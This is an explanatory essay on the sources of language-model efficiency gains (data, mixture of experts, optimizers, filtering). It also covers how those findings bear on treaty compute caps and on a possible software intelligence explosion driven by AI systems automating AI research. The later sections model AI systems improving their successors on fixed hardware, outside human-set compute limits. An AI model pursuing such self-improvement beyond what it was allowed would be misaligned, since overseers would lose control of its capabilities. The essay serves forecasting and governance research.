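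"Better data" here means data that leads to higher scores on these ten benchmarks. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes research papers, code, legal opinions and patents, scored much lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such variety helps little with English multiple-choice questions, and that The Pile's greater size might help larger models.

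Most of their datasets are different selections from the same web crawl, so the experiment did not measure the value of expert-written or synthetic text. Such text could help a lot. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

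### Changes that make larger runs possible

Patel and Han argue that better recipes helped mainly by removing obstacles to scaling, rather than by saving compute. As models, contexts and computer clusters grow, training signals explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes too slow. Much research on model design has gone into solving these problems, and Patel and Han list the placement of normalization, better initial weights, mixture of experts, more efficient forms of attention and FlashAttention as examples.

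A compute-equivalent gain cannot measure an improvement that keeps training stable as models grow, because it assumes that the old method would match the new one if given enough extra compute. If the old recipe becomes unstable beyond a certain size, no amount of compute closes the gap. At a small scale, where both recipes train without trouble, the same improvement can have almost no visible effect. For example, OLMo-2 adds normalization inside its attention layers, which Patel and Han think may matter mainly in larger models.

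Their experiment included no large runs, so it did not test the argument, but they saw a small case of the problem when their version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on The Pile. The argument also fits Amodei's Big Blob hypothesis, which included numerical stability among the few things that matter.

### What made GPT-2 cheaper to match

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes also offers a possible breakdown of the roughly 600-fold difference in cost between GPT-2 and nanochat, the small project that matches it:

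| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Engineering for particular hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |
| Total | 600× |

This is a rough estimate that Byrnes did not check in detail. The hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's estimate that computing power per dollar grows by 30% a year. Byrnes chose the other three factors to be plausible and to multiply to the known total. Factors of 10 for algorithms and 4 for data would fit just as well.

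He gives data the largest share because nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a carefully selected collection of educational pages, and the comparison used tests of reasoning and knowledge. His factor of 5 for algorithms works out to about 1.26 per year, close to the 1.24 that Patel and Han later measured. The agreement is encouraging, but his factor is a guess, so it doesn't confirm their measurement.

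One reader replied that engineering improvements had contributed less than Byrnes first thought. According to published figures, large training runs used 30% of their chips' theoretical capacity for a 2019 model, 38–55% for two systems in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025, which is less than a twofold range. Byrnes accepted that utilization had stayed roughly constant and revised his essay. A 2.5-fold gain is still possible for GPT-2 if its original training run was unusually inefficient.

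The same exchange shows how hard it is to tell afterward whether a gain came from data or algorithms. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 needed to reach the same score on a common-sense test. The reader took this as a large algorithmic gain made without distilled or synthetic data. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training collection contained about 20 times more text from books. Neither explanation can be ruled out without a model from one group trained on the other group's data.

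### Mixture of experts

Patel and Han's recipes used the whole network for every token. Most leading open models now use a mixture of experts, which replaces each feed-forward block with many blocks, called experts. A small router network picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token, and its training compute depends mainly on the ones it uses.

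Gundlach and colleagues credited this design with a constant gain of about 2. Forethought argues that the gain is larger and grows with scale, citing estimates of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They held the computation per token constant and varied the total number of experts, so the share of experts active for each token ranged from 100% down to 0.8%. Loss fell as the active share shrank at every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the compute-equivalent gain over an ordinary transformer rose with the budget. Their fitted formula implies that at an active share of about 3%, this gain grows by roughly a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew much faster, by a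 factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase.

Tian and colleagues then tested a prediction from the formula. They trained two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which about 0.85 billion are active for each token, and the other was an ordinary model with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh as much compute, finished with a lower training loss and did slightly better on benchmarks.

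The sevenfold figure compares the two designs on equal amounts of text. The ordinary model was trained on 164 tokens per parameter, about eight times the usual ratio, so a larger one trained on less text could have reached the same loss with less compute. The mixture-of-experts model was also far from the usual ratio, so it is unclear how the figure would change if both were rebalanced. The mixture-of-experts model also needs more memory, because the hardware must hold all 17.5 billion of its parameters, nearly three times as many as in the ordinary model.

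The estimate of 20 comes from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* by Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024). They too found that the advantage widens with model size and training budget, and that the common practice of making each expert as large as an ordinary feed-forward block is almost never the best choice. But their estimate, made at a hundredth of the compute, is nearly three times Tian and colleagues', so the size of the gain is far from settled.

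It was once unclear whether the benefit of mixture-of-experts routing grows or shrinks as models get larger. According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), an influential 2022 study found that it shrinks. That study kept the dataset fixed, while later studies trained larger models on more text, which may explain why their results differed.

The design has also improved. Tian and colleagues cite a 2024 model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, that performed about as well as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. That is a gain of about 2.5. The gain of 7 came from a sparser 2025 design, so a factor of 2 may still be reasonable for the period up to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

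### Optimizers

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, the standard optimizer, often claiming that these halve the training needed. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of them with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately and measured how many tokens it needed to reach a given loss.

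Most of the claimed gains came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Many earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3, including a learning rate of 0.0006 for small models. Changing only that rate made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues searched for the best AdamW rate at 130 million parameters and found it was 0.008. The 2020 team's formula gives about 0.0006 at this size, so their models may also have trained too slowly, although the best rate depends on the rest of the recipe.

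The best new optimizers sped up training by a factor of at most 1.4 compared with a well-tuned AdamW. The fastest, including Muon and SOAP, adjust each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW adjusts every number separately. Their speedup fell from about 1.4 at the smallest model size to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved benchmark scores. The scaling laws that Wen and colleagues fitted to these runs predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

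In a later study, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no such decline among models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) correctly for each size, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer kept a speedup of nearly 1.4 times. With the wrong adjustment, the speedup vanished quickly as the models grew. They suspect that incorrect adjustment explains the conflicting results.

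Their explanation is plausible for Wen and colleagues' largest models. Wen and colleagues used smaller runs to predict the best settings for 1.2 billion parameters, but they checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. Muon's settings at that size could have been slightly wrong, and a small error could matter because a gain of 1.1 instead of 1.4 corresponds to a difference in loss of only about 1%.

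A gain can also depend on how long a model trains, but *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) found that Muon needed 1.4 to 1.7 times fewer tokens than AdamW, and that this advantage changed little as training runs grew longer relative to model size. Across the three studies, the gain is modest and probably holds at moderate scale if researchers tune carefully. None of them shows what happens at hundreds of billions of parameters, though Moonshot has used a variant of Muon for models of that size and larger.

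### Data filtering

The evidence for shrinking gains is stronger for data filtering, which keeps only the text that looks most useful. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports more than 500 training runs with up to about 10²² FLOP. Its method ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. Keeping the top tenth improved results as much as using 4.7 times the compute on average, but this multiplier ranged from 1.8 on a test of resolving pronouns to 10.4 on school science questions. Models trained this way ranked first on the ten targeted benchmarks but third on 39 others.

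The best quality filter was less strict at larger compute budgets. At 10²⁰ FLOP, training on the top 3% of the text worked best. At 10²² FLOP the best fraction was the top 10%, and according to the fitted curves it rises to 30% by 10²³. Small models train on so little text that they should use only the best of it, but large models need more variety than such a small subset provides.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which dataset gives the best model when compute is unlimited. They compared a 670-million-token sample of the Common Crawl web archive with five filtered versions of it. However long it trained, a model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample, given enough passes through the data. Even adding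 documents with their words in random order eventually lowered the loss, since related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a scrambled page.

Repetition partly explains the reversal. A strict filter leaves little text, so a long run repeats it many times, and the model learns less from each pass. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found the same pattern in models trained on images with captions. A filter that kept a tenth of the data helped short runs but hurt long ones, in which the model saw each remaining example about 32 times.

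Filtering is still worthwhile at current budgets. Mohri and colleagues tested samples of up to 10 billion tokens and projected that, for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the largest training run they cite and far beyond their own experiments. Still, the trend suggests that Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data at 10¹⁹ FLOP would be smaller at the frontier, at least the part from filtering. Patel and Han also expect a smaller gain, because a large model has spare capacity for mediocre text.

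### Small choices within the transformer family

The narrow 2020 finding that a model's proportions have little effect on performance has also held up in mixture-of-experts models. Tian and colleagues varied attention's share of the computation between 20% and 50% with little effect on performance. Replacing the first few expert layers with ordinary layers also barely changed efficiency. The share of experts active for each token had a large effect, but the 2020 team had not tested anything similar.

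In the rest of the recipe, changing one detail generally matters little, but many changes together can add up. Six years of published improvements made Patel and Han's small models 3.7 times as compute-efficient, reducing the compute needed to reach a given loss by almost three-quarters. At the 2020 scaling exponent, that gain is equivalent to a 6% reduction in loss. It is small compared with the growth in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was about 5,000-fold by Ord's figures.

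A developer who concluded from the 2020 paper that any reasonable settings would do could have lost a factor of 2 through the learning rate alone. Keeping to ordinary transformers would have meant missing a gain that may now be a factor of 7 or more and probably grows with compute. Both are exceptions to the broad claim that details are unimportant.

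## What the answer means for compute limits and forecasts

The source of efficiency gains matters to people who worry about superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Some of them want an international limit on training compute. Such a limit would become less effective as new methods achieved more with the same number of operations. Others fear that AI systems could take over AI research and quickly improve their successors on existing hardware. Both problems are smaller if most past efficiency gains came from growing compute.

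### How quickly a fixed cap loses force

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²² FLOP. For comparison, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

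If methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years a run at the cap can do what takes g^t × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The result depends heavily on g:

| Gain per year | Source of the rate | Loss of force in ten years | Years until a capped run matches one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues (2024), from published language models | about 59,000× | 6 |
| 1.57× | Patel and Han, for data and recipes together | about 90× | 14 |
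| 1.24× | Patel and Han, for recipes alone | about 9× | 29 |

The last column uses roughly the largest training run that Mohri and colleagues cite. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the cap would keep AI below that level for less than six years, compared with a generation at 1.24×.

None of these rates is certain to continue. Researchers could run out of good ideas, or find them faster with AI's help. Even at 1.5× a year, the low end of the first estimate's range, progress would weaken the cap 58-fold in a decade. The other two estimates come from training runs far smaller than the cap allows.

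Scher and colleagues relied on the 3× figure to argue that the treaty must restrict research as well as compute. Their draft requires any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. If a given capability needs a third as many chips each year, inspectors would have to lower that threshold by the same factor. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them equal about 50 to 160 PCs. At 3× a year, the threshold would fall to a single PC in four or five years, even if chips did not improve. At 1.57× this would take 9 to 11 years, and at 1.24× about 18 to 24.

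Better chips add to the problem by making it cheaper to secretly break a cap measured in FLOP, though they do not weaken the cap itself. The think tank CNAS (2024) projected that the cost of training a model of a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years from hardware and algorithmic improvements combined.

### Why scale-dependent gains make a cap more durable

Forethought argues in its notes on scale-dependent algorithms that the 3× rate doesn't reliably predict progress under a compute cap. If transformers gained much of their advantage over older networks from larger training runs, that part of the yearly improvement would stop when the runs stopped growing.

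Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute budgets grew. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same changes raised efficiency only 155-fold. These gains average about 3.5× and 1.9× a year. At the lower rate, a developer under a compute cap could do after ten years what would take about 550 times as much compute today. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which can happen only once. Forethought concludes that a compute cap would work better than earlier estimates implied and that there is less need to ban research.

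The height of the cap also matters, because Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that scale-dependent progress may improve capabilities much more at large fixed budgets than at small ones. The treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a million times higher than the 10¹⁸ FLOP in Forethought's comparison, so many methods that would be nearly useless at the smaller scale could help under the cap. Developers already use transformers and the Chinchilla split, but any undiscovered method that works well at 10²⁴ FLOP would weaken the cap.

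Forethought's argument also depends on how the benefits of training after the text-prediction stage change with scale, and there is little evidence on this. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward, and small models seem to stop improving sooner. Both points suggest that the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with scale, but nobody has measured its compute-equivalent gain across a wide range of budgets.

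Scher and colleagues give two other reasons to restrict research, and both would still apply if the average rate of algorithmic progress were lower. A single discovery can bring years of progress with little warning, as they say the transformer did. Approaches other than deep learning might also need far less compute. They acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary because capabilities could still improve through algorithms if only compute were limited.

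### Holding back algorithms while compute grows

Scale-dependent gains are a problem for the opposite policy, which lets compute grow and tries to slow algorithmic progress. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Forethought, the proposal, called AI 2040, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

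Forethought expects that to be difficult, because a scale-dependent improvement becomes easier to notice as compute grows. In a small experiment, a new method may barely beat a well-tuned old one, so researchers may dismiss the difference. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and its advantage would have been obvious.

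In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If an undiscovered method's advantage grew at the same rate, a 10% gain at 10²⁶ FLOP could become a roughly 200-fold gain at 10³². The transformer is the most extreme case known, so most new methods would presumably gain less. But a regulator would have to prevent every such discovery, and large-scale experiments would keep making these discoveries easier.

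*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a follow-up to AI 2040, discusses a related criticism from Tom Davidson of Forethought. Davidson calls the additional compute "dry tinder", because companies could quickly redirect it to capabilities research if the rules broke down. The follow-up suggests a version of the plan that mainly limits compute and notes that this version would be easier to enforce.

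### Could AI research speed itself up on fixed hardware?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case for a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Once AI systems can do all of AI research, better software makes them more capable or cheaper to run. This expands the effective research workforce, which then produces still better software, and the loop can continue without new chips.

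Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a model in which A is software efficiency and the research workforce is proportional to it:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort. As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

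Chan and colleagues take central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. With the average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. This calculation ignores limits on compute and data, and for two of the three areas the uncertainty interval for r includes values below 1.

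Scale dependence could reverse the result. Companies increased both their research effort and their training compute over the years the data covers, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from larger training runs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias r upward. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), if algorithmic progress were half as fast at constant training compute, r would also halve, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

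Halving the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below 1. In the model used by Chan and colleagues, halving progress this way doubles β, and each doubling of efficiency then takes about one and a half times as long as the last. A reduction of this size is plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Gundlach and colleagues' results as a gain of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, the small-scale rate is less than half the frontier rate.

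Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. Better algorithms raise A, but this helps only while A is less than T. If T stays at 1,000, raising A from 10 to 1,000 increases capability a hundredfold, but raising it further has no effect. Automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but nobody would have enough compute to benefit from them.

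*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Its model assumes that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows too. It also assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen. The forecast therefore shows what to expect if algorithmic progress depends on compute, but it isn't evidence of that dependence.

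### New scales and new incentives

The past dependence of algorithmic progress on compute may be a poor guide to what automated researchers could do. Forethought's notes compare the supply of algorithms to a series of pools, each opening at a certain amount of compute. Some pools may hold much more than others. If an intelligence explosion began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, automated researchers might find many methods that were useless at 10²⁷, even if hardware stopped growing at that point.

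Incentives may also explain part of the historical pattern. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. An AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for ways to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Anson Ho is more doubtful, and asks in Epoch AI's newsletter why nobody has already found large gains at constant compute if they are easy to find. A much larger and more capable workforce might find them, but there is no direct evidence that it would.

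New methods are also harder to test if their improvements appear only in large runs, because fixed hardware limits how many large runs researchers can do. Chan and colleagues cite the 2020 scaling laws as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments. Extrapolation works best when small runs give an accurate slope, and it is uncertain whether they do even in the LSTM comparison.

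### Automating work on data

Compute may be less of a bottleneck if much of past progress came from data. Ho suggests that AI systems might sustain an explosion by building better reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks and automatic checks that models practise on. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text is probably a one-time gain, but that AI could automate producing data for later training.

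Better data has so far come mostly from people, through their writing, expert demonstrations or software, but AI systems that surpass human experts would have to produce data better than anything they could copy. Forethought's essay on data argues that they could, because reinforcement learning already generates solutions above human level and a model can produce better examples by thinking for longer. Each step might take 50% longer than it otherwise would, but the same proportional delay would apply to every step, so progress could still accelerate.

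This reply only partly avoids the compute limit, because thinking for longer and practising on more tasks both use compute, which is fixed by assumption. According to the same essay, scale-dependent algorithms could still stop an explosion, and its optimistic argument covers only the supply of data.

### Faster software progress

The return to research, r, also depends on how fast software has been improving. Ho notes that earlier estimates used the rate of 3× a year, while his own best guess is 10×, which would raise r. He nevertheless considers an explosion less likely than he did before, because he expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, though not strong enough to rule one out.

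In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research as the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. If both grow threefold a year, the return is 1. If efficiency grows tenfold instead, the return is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Halving that to allow for scale dependence brings it back to roughly 1.

Cunningham and colleagues then ask how much each new model must help research for progress to sustain itself. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, making training 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. With a return of 1, each additional point must raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points added since February 2025 and get about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold. They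 think the engineers' estimate is probably too high.

| Assumption about software progress | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, all of it possible at fixed compute | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3× a year, half as fast at fixed compute | 0.5 | 31% |
| 10× a year, all of it possible at fixed compute | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10× a year, half as fast at fixed compute | 1.05 | 15% |

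The threshold is below 9% only in the third row, which combines the fastest estimate of software progress with the assumption that none of that progress needed larger training runs. Ho's guess of 10× comes from years in which compute was growing quickly, so it does not support that assumption.
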